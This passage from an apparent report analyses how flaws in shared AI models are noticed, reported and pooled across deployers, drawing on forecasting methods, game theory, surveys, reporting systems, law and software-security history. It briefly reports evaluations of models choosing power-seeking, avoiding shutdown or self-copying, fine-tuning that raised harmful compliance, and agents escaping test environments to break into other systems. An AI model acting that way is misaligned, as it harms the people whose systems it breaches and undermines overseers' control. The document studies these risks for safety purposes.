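Studies of real products have found similar results. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, examined 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT and found that over 95% lacked adequate protection against misuse, often because they had inherited or amplified weaknesses of OpenAI's own models. So the first assumption looks sound for products that don't modify the model and receive similar requests. It is weaker where requests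 differ, but most of these experiments could not show this because they gave every system the same inputs.

### Does the flaw look the same in each product?

Neumann and Singh sort the effects of the components around a model into five kinds. A component can add information, such as documents the software looks up; change the model's behavior through instructions or further training; bring in a user's history; remove material, as a safety filter does; or reformat the answer.

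Neumann and Singh use a made-up example of a support chatbot at a workplace to support their argument. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee mentioned a passing worry, and the company now has a formal report on file. Someone who complained would probably describe an overreaction, which would do little to identify the component that caused it. Neumann and Singh measured nothing themselves, but other researchers have measured the effects of single components.

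A deployer's standing instructions to a model make up its system prompt. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models about a user's background, such as their religion, health or politics, using 50 descriptions in all. They put this information either in the system prompt or in the user's message, then asked the models to describe various groups and compared the tone. All six models showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. Two deployers could therefore give a model the same information in different places, see different amounts of the same bias, and be unable to tell why, because neither can read the other's prompt.

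*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models handle stored memories about their users, found no such sensitivity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, whether its system prompt was in the style of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The comparison used only 50 samples, but it agrees with the small effect of prompting style that Nogueira and colleagues measured. Perhaps a fact that bears on the answer matters much more than general style, but these three experiments are too different to settle that.

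**Retrieval and filters.** Retrieval means looking up documents to add to a request. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) compared two safety layers around the same model, with the same retrieval set-up, on 400 questions. Answers were faithful to the documents 89.5% of the time with one layer and 82.0% with the other. This 7.5-point difference is far larger than the 0.2-point rise that took a single deployer a month to detect in the earlier example. A difference between two deployers' error rates might therefore come entirely from their safety layers and reveal nothing about the model. Retrieval can also introduce a fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, notes that a model trained to lack a dangerous behaviour may still acquire it from online retrieval tools.

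**Fine-tuning.** Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *DataShield* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on collections of harmless instructions. One collection left Meta's Llama 3 about as safe as before but made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 much less safe. A different collection made Llama 3 less safe too. Its rate of compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 12.75% to 60%, even after the researchers had removed the riskiest-looking fifth of the examples. A deployer in that position would have a dangerous product even though its training examples looked harmless, and other deployers of the original model would see nothing wrong.

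Deployers also change how a flaw appears when they fix it in their own products. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested adding advice drawn from one model's reasoning to another model's prompt. The advice fixed 47.3% of the failures that only the second model had made and 21.3% of those that both had made. A deployer that found such advice could fix many of its own bad outputs by rewriting its prompt. It would then have little reason to contact the developer, and the flaw would remain in everyone else's products.

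Nogueira and colleagues, who read about 650 faulty programs by hand, found the clearest evidence that one cause can produce many symptoms. For one problem, which required working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns. Most had the same mistake, which was to rely on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignore where the values lay. The researchers call this an illusion of diversity. In other problems the symptoms matched exactly. For example, many programs used the same slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

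This variety supports the many-eyes argument, because the more varied the products, the better the chance that one of them will make the flaw easy to see. Suppose a model miscounts the days in any period that includes 29 February. A law firm's summariser has a filter that deletes sentences with inconsistent dates, so its lawyers see only a summary with a clause missing. A programmer's coding tool produces a billing program that will go wrong once every four years. But the shop's chatbot, which has no filter, tells a customer that 30 days from 10 February 2028 is 12 March, and the customer can check a calendar and see that it is 11 March.

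The same variety supports the small-slice argument. The three deployers would report a missing clause, a billing bug and a wrong returns date, and nobody reading those reports would have an obvious reason to connect them. If a flaw had 16 equally common symptoms and someone matched reports by symptom alone, they would need about six reports, on average, before two matched, based on the birthday calculation used earlier. With one symptom, they would need two. A filter can even make a conspicuous flaw visible only in statistics, by catching most of the absurd outputs and leaving only a slight rise in blank replies.

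Such reports would be easier to connect if a pooled record held both the model's raw output and what each product showed its users.

### Forecasting flaws that only mass use reveals

A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests before release, and users may then send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use the small test to predict how the model would behave at the larger scale.

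A model's replies vary, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first try may get an unsafe one on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. For a specified output, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the output to occur. The few requests with the highest p often account for most of the risk, and the method estimates how high the largest p will be as the number of requests grows.

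It works in three steps.

1. Convert each test request's p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ and a is negative.
3. The worst of n requests should be roughly the one whose score a share 1/n of requests exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

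For example, suppose the worst request in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although no request in the original test came near that rate.

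Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for harmful information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes and models they tested, they came that close in 72% of cases. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores. An error of up to tenfold is large, but a developer can still use the forecast to distinguish a behaviour expected once a year from one expected every day.

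In another experiment, more relevant to deployers, they generated 100,000 system prompts as rough stand-ins for separate products. Each prompt told the model to assist in some field, such as sales or medicine, with some personality. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among as many as 90,000, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when none of the tested prompts had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is the situation that matters most before release.

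If one deployer in 100,000 writes a prompt that triggers a fault, the fault is rare across the model's use but routine in that one product. This supports the many-eyes argument, since a test of 1,000 prompts would probably miss the fault, while wide release would expose it. But no other deployer would see the fault, and the one that did would suspect its own unusual prompt, with some justification.

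Other rare faults are spread thinly across many requests. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one bad output can be high even when no single request is likely to cause one. If every reply has a one-in-10-million chance of showing a fault, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of catching it, while a product that sends 10 million replies a day has a 63% chance of showing it each day. A user who gets the bad reply and asks again will almost certainly get a normal one, and support staff tend to close cases when they can't reproduce the fault.

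The researchers only simulated deployments less than a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers. To use the method, a developer also has to name the behaviour in advance. A developer could forecast how often a model will give out a particular kind of harmful information, but nobody would have thought to forecast a missing password check in projects that use one outdated library.

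### Noticing a flaw without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what counted as a failure. Kim and colleagues had marked answers, Nogueira and colleagues had about 30 tests for each problem, and Toups and colleagues could compare three services' outputs on the same recording. In effect, they had a pooled record with the errors already labelled. Their results show how much evidence of a shared flaw exists, but they do not estimate the detection lag, because nobody had to notice the errors for themselves. A researcher could measure the lag by planting a known, harmless fault in a model that serves several organisations and recording who reported it and when, but none of these researchers did so.

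Interviews with practitioners in *Beyond One Output* (2026) suggest that noticing a model's flaws takes effort. Practitioners said that a single output can give a misleading picture of a model. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in search of unusual behaviour. Another complained that any one output from model A could equally have come from model B. These practitioners were deliberately studying outputs, which few users of a returns chatbot would do.

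Deployers also have good reason to suspect their own set-up before the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) traced failures that users had reported in three families of open models. Faults in the users' computing environment or configuration accounted for 74% of the failures with Llama, 73% with Qwen and 58% with DeepSeek. Those users ran the models themselves, and a company that calls a model through an API has less to misconfigure, so its share is probably lower. Even so, a support engineer who had learned from such cases to blame the set-up would usually be right. But when the model was at fault, the engineer might change a setting, see a normal reply on the next try and record the wrong cause.

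## Experiments and surveys on reporting and combining what people know

Suppose a support engineer at the online shop correctly concludes that the model has started to miscount days. Two of the five steps of detection remain. She has to tell somebody outside the shop, and somebody has to connect her report with others. Economists and psychologists have studied both steps in the laboratory for decades, though mostly with students rather than companies. For AI, the evidence comes from surveys of business leaders and staff, and from audits of the places that should receive reports.

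### Whether anyone reports

To report a fault, the shop's engineer has to reproduce it, remove customers' details and find the right form. If the developer then repairs the model, every deployer benefits, including those that did nothing. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his game, N people decide separately whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit B, but each volunteer loses C, which is smaller than B. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

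Each player would rather leave the job to someone else, but would do it if sure that nobody else would. If all players are alike and cannot consult one another, the natural solution is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each stays silent with the same probability q and neither choice pays better than the other. A player who reports gets B − C for certain. A player who stays silent gets B unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which is worth B(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when q^(N−1) = C/B, so the chance that all N players stay silent is

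q^N = (C/B)^(N/(N−1)).

If a report takes $300 of staff time and a repair is worth $1,000 to each deployer, C/B is 0.3.

| Deployers that have seen the flaw | Chance that a given one reports | Expected number of reports | Chance of no report | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 | 9% | 49% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 26% | 36% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.21 | 30% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 1.20 | 30% | 34% |

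As more deployers see a flaw, each relies more on the others to report it, so the chance that none does rises towards 30%. On average, the developer hears from about one deployer, whether ten or a thousand have seen the flaw. In Diekmann's game, one report is enough. In practice, a developer could easily blame a single odd report on the deployer's own instructions, and the chance of receiving more than one report is only about one in three.

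Laboratory experiments support half of this prediction. Axel Franzen, in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (1995), had people play the game once, in groups of 2 to 101. About 65% volunteered in pairs, and 20% to 40% in groups of seven or more. Individual willingness fell, as the theory predicts, but by far less than it predicts. If even 20% of 101 people volunteer independently, the chance that nobody does is less than one in a billion.

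Goeree, Holt and Smith found the same pattern in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017). Volunteering became less common as groups grew, but groups with no volunteer at all became rarer, the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts. They explain this with a model in which people respond to incentives imperfectly. The equilibrium requires each of a thousand players to volunteer with a probability of almost exactly 0.12%, and real people are not that precise. Some volunteer out of conscience, or because they misjudge the odds. If 5% of people report however large the group is, the chance that nobody reports is 60% in a group of ten and 0.6% in a group of a hundred.

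*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), an older and more famous experiment, found that people were less likely to get help when they thought others could also hear the emergency. John Darley and Bibb Latané put students alone in small rooms, where they talked over an intercom and heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of those who believed that only they could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. If members of real groups behaved this way and decided independently, nobody would help in about 15% of cases, whether there were one, two or five listeners, because the extra people would almost exactly make up for each person's greater reluctance.

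Outside the laboratory, having more bystanders seems to help. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera recordings of 219 public quarrels and fights in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. So the evidence on people counts against the idea that adding observers makes it more likely that no one speaks up, and gives the many-eyes argument some support at the reporting step.

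These findings apply only partly to deployers. Everyone in these studies could tell that something was wrong, and players of the game also knew that one volunteer would fix it. A deployer can't be sure that other deployers share its fault, that a report will lead to a repair, or that nobody has reported it already. It may also be able to protect its product more cheaply by rewriting its own prompt. If that costs $50, the developer's repair is worth at most $50 to it. If this benefit (B) is less than the cost of reporting (C), a company that considers only its own interest will not report, and adding a thousand more companies like it makes no difference.

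A deployer that loses more from the flaw than others do has a stronger reason to act. In later experiments with unequal players, Diekmann (1993) found that those with the most to gain volunteered more often than the rest, although the mixed-strategy equilibrium predicts the opposite. The large deployers that would collect enough cases soonest are probably also the most likely to report.

### Groups that miss what their members know

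Even several reports may not reveal a flaw if each contains a different piece of the evidence, like the missing clause, the billing bug and the wrong returns date in the leap-year example. Psychologists study a similar problem called a hidden profile, in which a group's combined facts point to one answer but each member's own facts point to another.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. One candidate was the best on the full evidence, and 83% of groups chose that candidate when every member had read all of it. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave each member only some of the best candidate's good points, so a rival looked stronger to most of them. The four members still had all the facts between them and were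 free to talk, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

Discussion dwells on what everybody already knew partly because a fact that more members know has more chances to be mentioned. If each member who knows a fact mentions it independently with probability p, a fact known to n members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 30%, a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance.

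The result has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had all of it. Groups did better when they discussed more of the facts that only one member knew. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

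Giving one person all the facts does not always solve the problem. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) first gave people a misleading part of the evidence and then all of it. Many kept their first preference because they gave more weight to the facts that fitted it. An engineer who has already blamed a prompt may read other companies' reports in the same way. This is a reason to give a pooled record to someone who has not investigated any of the cases.

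These small groups resemble deployers only loosely, and most of the differences make it harder for deployers to combine what they know. The students knew they were a group, shared a question and had no reason to withhold anything. The shop and the law firm don't know of each other or that they share a question, and they owe their customers confidentiality. If people at one table fail to combine a few dozen facts, deployers who don't know of each other are unlikely to do it by chance.

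Deployers, however, don't need to persuade one another or vote. They can all write to the same developer, which can compare reports for months and test a suspicion by running the model. Also, not every flaw is a hidden profile. If a hundred deployers' chatbots all repeat one word for a page, the deployers all have the same information, and the first report is enough. The experiments apply best to flaws that look different from product to product, and for those flaws they support the small-slice argument.

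### What happens to AI failures inside companies

Surveys suggest that companies have plenty of failures to report. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, gives headline figures from its companion study of October 2026, *The cost of AI failure*. Three-quarters of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and 38% had a programme for governing AI. For its research on AI, BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine countries or regions and seven sectors. The figures do not separate faults in a shared model from bad data, staff mistakes or poor set-up, so they do not show how many of these organisations had met the same flaw.

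It is less clear how many businesses have a procedure for handling such failures. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that 47% of businesses in BSI's new poll have a formal process for managing AI incidents. But in BSI's 2025 research, 47% was the share that controlled their use of AI through formal processes of any kind, as Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis* reported at the time. In the same research, only 29% had a process for managing AI incidents, and about a third had one for logging concerns. The share with an incident process may have risen since, as the share with a governance programme did, from 24% to 38%. But a rise from 29% to 47% would be large, and the two 47% figures may be the same figure described differently.

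Without a log, a company cannot count its own errors or add them to a pooled record. Even a log of complaints does not give an error rate. BSI (2026), summarising its earlier research, reported that 35% of organisations formally assessed how their AI systems performed. The other 65% would have had no reliable baseline for noticing a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.2%, which weakens the most generous assumption in the probability models.

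Tracing the causes of an AI failure is harder still. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, only 42% of respondents said their organisation could explain an AI failure to its leaders or to regulators, according to TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could stop AI in a crisis*. One in five did not know who would be responsible for a failure. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had never run an exercise in responding to an AI incident.

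Reports of AI incidents do seem to reach senior leaders within a company. IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at employers with at least 1,000 staff in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership within a year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI policy or framework in response. A new internal policy may protect that company, but other deployers don't learn about the incident from it.

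All these figures are self-reported, and the organisations behind them have a commercial interest in the results. BSI sells certification for AI management, IBM sells governance software and ISACA sells training. Each gains if companies worry about their procedures, so any bias would probably exaggerate the failures and gaps.

### Where reports go and where they stop

Companies and researchers who decide to report a flaw then face the difficulty of finding someone to report it to. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel was meant for which flaw.

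The forms differ so much that a report written for one is of little use for another. They range from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Three of the four developers' forms are for security vulnerabilities and the other is for safety incidents, so a shop whose chatbot miscounts days would struggle to find a place to report the problem. The shop could still write to customer support or press a thumbs-down button, but its message would arrive among thousands of others that have nothing to do with the model.

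Most of the forms also don't ask for details that would help someone connect two reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to repair a fault, they need to know the model's version, where the user was, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most systems ask only for the model's name. If a fault affects requests that pass through one cloud company's servers, a developer that receives 20 reports naming the model but not the route can't tell from them that the requests shared a route.

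Reports then tend to stay with whoever receives them. Eight of the 12 systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model could have the same weakness. They judge flaw reporting for AI to be decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software. Their study describes formal channels and the people who design or use them, mostly security researchers, academics and developers. It does not measure how many flaws go unreported, and the groups they consulted did not include companies that only build on a model.

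Public records of AI failures depend heavily on journalists. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Mills says added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, or about 700 a year. If BSI's three-quarters applied to just 10,000 companies, and each affected company had only one failure, there would be 7,500 failures. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the public record contains a small and unusual selection of failures.

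Companies could also disclose failures to their investors. Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often they do in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026). They took 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 from the database and matched 307 to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matches. The researchers then searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in the 12 months after each incident.

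Chincholikar and Chawla could identify four of the 307 incidents in the filings. For three more, a company mentioned a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence without describing the incident. For another 278, the filings had only general language about a similar technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 they had nothing related. To check that their search terms had not missed anything, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure.

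The incidents that companies disclosed in their filings had usually cost a great deal or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business. The researchers detected no effect of severity on disclosure, but with only seven disclosures they could have detected only a very large one. In 49 cases the listed company had developed the system but not operated it. A model's developer is in the same position when a deployer's product goes wrong. The companies' filings mentioned none of those 49 cases, not even their legal consequences.

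The low count does not show that anyone broke the law. Companies have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an embarrassing chatbot reply at Alphabet rarely meets that standard. All 307 incidents were already public, so the audit measures what filings add to the public record and excludes failures that never reached the press. But it does rule out the hope that filings will reveal a flaw that does a little damage at many companies. If a flaw cost each of 500 deployers a few thousand dollars, the loss would be too small for any of them to mention, and an investor who read every filing would not learn of it.

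### Remedies and the steps they would repair

Most proposed remedies take effect after somebody has recognised a fault. They make reporting easier or compulsory (the fourth step of detection) or combine reports (the fifth). They do little to detect a bad output that nobody saw or that a customer thought was correct.

**Standard flaw reports** would mainly repair the fourth step. FLARE-AI, a study by Longpre and colleagues, presents a form of the same name with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether harm has occurred and whether a malicious person could exploit the flaw. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

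Diekmann's formula gives a rough estimate of what this might achieve. If the form cut the cost of a report from $300 to $50, C/B would fall from 0.3 to 0.05. Among many deployers, the chance that nobody reports would then fall from 30% to 5%, and the chance of two or more reports would rise from 34% to 80%. The experiments suggest that the formula overestimates the chance that nobody reports in large groups, but a lower cost should still help.

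FLARE-AI is a working demonstration rather than an established service. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but its designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting. It keeps no central copy of submissions. This protects reporters and avoids creating a store of unfixed weaknesses that attackers could steal, but it leaves the fifth step to the recipients.

**A disclosure coordination centre**, the central body that Longpre and Appel proposed, would take on that fifth step. Similar bodies already exist for software. CERT, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has long coordinated reports of security holes that affect several companies. It has begun to accept reports of AI vulnerabilities, as have the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the research organisation MITRE. None of them is set up to detect a small rise in a model's error rate, such as from 2%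 to 2.2% of figures misstated.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for a national database through which companies would report AI incidents to the US government. Supporters of the database compare it with existing federal systems for aviation incidents and faulty medical devices. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (December 2025) noted that no such centralised database existed. The database would also need reports from deployers that had looked for problems and found none, but the proposals concentrate on incidents and flaws, so those deployers would have nothing to submit.

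**The Shared AI Findings Exchange**, or SAFE, would address the fourth and fifth steps for one class of failure. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft in August 2026 on behalf of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies and other organisations. According to Channel Dive, members would notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, report an incident to the exchange within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days, subject to legal and security limits. The exchange would look for causes that incidents share and publish advice based on them.

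The draft covers security incidents involving AI agents and would mostly exclude ordinary wrong answers. It followed cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. The August document was a request for comments, so the exchange was not yet operating, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. Members would still be expected to report incidents involving commercial models, but the exchange would lack the two developers' own records, which could show whether the same fault had occurred at companies that never joined.

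**Legal duties** could cover companies that would never report voluntarily, and the European Union's are the most extensive. Article 73 of its AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to a national authority. The general limit is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread harm. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the authority. Reports from many deployers would then reach one company, which would fix the fourth step almost exactly as the small-slice argument requires. An authority that received several reports could begin the fifth step.

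That part of the law has little effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. But since August 2025, a separate duty in Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that most leading developers have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. One office therefore receives reports about all the largest models sold in Europe. It relies on the developers to find out what happened in their customers' products, but Article 55 doesn't require those customers to tell them.

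The threshold is high in both cases. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the duty to make a full report begins once the provider has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and the provider must in any event report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. But the provider can't become aware of an incident until somebody suspects the AI system. A flaw that slightly raises the error rate in thousands of products may never produce a case that qualifies.

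The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents under a dedicated item of the SEC's Form 8-K, but Chincholikar and Chawla point out that AI failures had no equivalent during the years they studied. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC specify which AI incidents count as material, with systematic model failures and major outages among their examples. If adopted, this would help with the fourth step by putting more failures on the public record, though only failures at listed companies, and only those large enough to interest investors.

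California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which can then compare their accounts with the developer's. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws concern catastrophic dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. Neither would cover a pharmacist's report that software has begun to misstate doses slightly more often, so the pharmacist would have to rely on the developer's ordinary support desk.

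## Records from software, medicine, food safety and the Post Office

Other fields dealt with shared faults long before anyone built products on AI models. A security hole in one programming language can expose millions of websites to attack, one dairy can make people ill in a dozen towns, and one drug can harm patients whose doctors have never met. These fields have records going back decades, so we can see how long people took to recognise a common cause and what helped them. How far their experience applies to AI depends on whether the cases share a linking mark, whether anyone has to report them, and whether the organisation best placed to combine the reports wants to know if they have a common cause.

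### Software and the people who search it

Raymond based his claim about many eyes on Linux, and researchers later tested it there. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, asked whether the claim holds for any number of programmers or whether a project can have too many. They compared records of who had changed which files in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the security holes later found in it. Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, made the same comparison with data up to 2010 and added the web programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

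Of the kernel files that nine or more programmers had changed in the 16 months before release, 44.4% later needed a security fix, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The other two programs, PHP and Wireshark, had a similar pattern. On average, five programmers had changed each vulnerable file in Linux and six in the other two programs, compared with between one and three for the remaining files. Meneely also mapped who worked with whom by linking any two programmers who had changed the same file within a month. To find the links that bridged groups with little other contact, he counted how many of the shortest paths through the network ran along each link. Vulnerable kernel files averaged 124 on this measure, and the others 18.

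These figures are weaker evidence against Raymond's claim than they seem. Programmers who change a file are writing it as well as reading it, and each change can add a mistake. Programmers had changed the average vulnerable kernel file 14.2 times and the average other file 4.0 times, so frequent changes may explain why many of the files were vulnerable. Meneely could also count only the vulnerabilities that people had discovered. More readers may find more of a file's vulnerabilities, as Raymond predicted, and the data can't distinguish such a file from one that had more vulnerabilities to begin with.

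Deployers use a shared model without changing it, so they can't spoil it as too many authors might spoil a file. They are more like outsiders who examine finished software. Many companies pay such people through bug bounty programmes, which offer a reward for each new security hole. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies and other organisations. The number of rewarded bugs, B, rose with the number of researchers taking part, h, roughly as

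B ∝ h^1.10.

A programme with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.1 times as many bugs reported, and one with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many. Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a bug, so the exponent would have been well below 1 if newcomers had mostly found bugs that others had already reported.

Individual researchers ran out of bugs much sooner than the programmes did. Maillart and colleagues estimated how a researcher's chance of finding another bug, and the reward for it, changed with each bug the researcher had already found. Within one programme, the chance fell faster than the reward rose, so on their fitted curves the expected payoff at the tenth bug was about 35% of that at the first. Across all programmes, it was about 55% higher at the tenth than at the first, which gave researchers a reason to switch programmes. They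 explain this with an older theory of software testing, which holds that because people have different skills and habits, having a new person test a program is like putting it in a slightly different environment. Once a researcher has found the bugs that their own habits expose, someone else has to find the next ones.

This is good evidence for the many-eyes argument, although it is only a correlation. Programmes that paid more, or belonged to more popular websites, also received more reports, and software with many bugs may attract more researchers because the bugs are easy to find.

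Researchers also shifted their attention to newer programmes. The typical programme's rate of discovery fell with time as 1/t^0.4, so ten weeks after launch it was about 40% of the rate after one week. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received one to two fewer reports that month. If people who test AI models behave the same way, a model will get its closest scrutiny in its first weeks and less and less after that, even if thousands of products still depend on it.

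Unlike bounty hunters, most users are not looking for faults. In 2015 Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, asked why people were still finding damaging security holes in open-source software if Raymond's law was true. He answered that "the eyeballs weren't really looking," according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). *Is open source security a myth* cites research on OpenBSD, an operating system whose volunteers are known for auditing its code. In that research, security holes dating from the earliest version studied had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

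In the earlier formula, inattentive users raise V, the number of replies, but not r, the chance that someone recognises a bad one.

PHP, one of the most widely used programs of the past decade, provided a more extreme example in October 2026, when an OpenAI model helped uncover critical flaws in it. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, counted the discovery among the most consequential that AI had made in security. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that the flaws could affect 70% of websites. Albergotti (2026), in *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems*, wrote that they had existed for more than a decade.

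Tom's Hardware also described a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into working attacks in two weeks. Both ages could be right if the fault had been in the code for over a decade and developers first found it two years earlier. If so, the case fits Torvalds's distinction between finding a problem and understanding it, although he thought finding was the harder part.

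Even so, the PHP bugs are weak evidence about faults that ordinary requests trigger. Maillart and colleagues cite a 1989 rule that testers have to run a routine about a billion times to reach a failure rate of one in a billion. Mass use easily provides that many runs, but nearly all of them are normal, and an attack usually depends on input that no normal visitor would send. A decade of ordinary web traffic could therefore fail to expose a flaw that a deliberate search found in weeks.

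Like PHP, a shared AI model has a great many users but few people who examine it closely. But a bug in an ordinary program usually causes the same failure whenever the program receives the same input, and an engineer who finds the faulty line can prove that two crashes have the same cause. A model may answer a question wrongly and then correctly on the next try, and it has no faulty line to find. Generally, no one is required to report either kind of fault. Companies that run bounties pay mostly for reports of security holes. A bounty for a slightly raised error rate would be hard to design, because no single hunter would see enough outputs to claim it.

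### Food poisoning and a common fingerprint

Food poisoning investigators have a reliable way to tell that two cases came from the same source, which AI deployers mostly lack. The bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* causes listeriosis, a rare but often severe infection that typically affects pregnant women and people with weak immune systems. The bacterium tolerates salt and grows in refrigerators, so it can survive in a factory or kitchen for years, and people may fall ill weeks after the meal that infected them. If a contaminated cheese made one person ill in each of seven towns over a year and a half, each patient's doctor would see only one case of a disease that turns up occasionally anyway.

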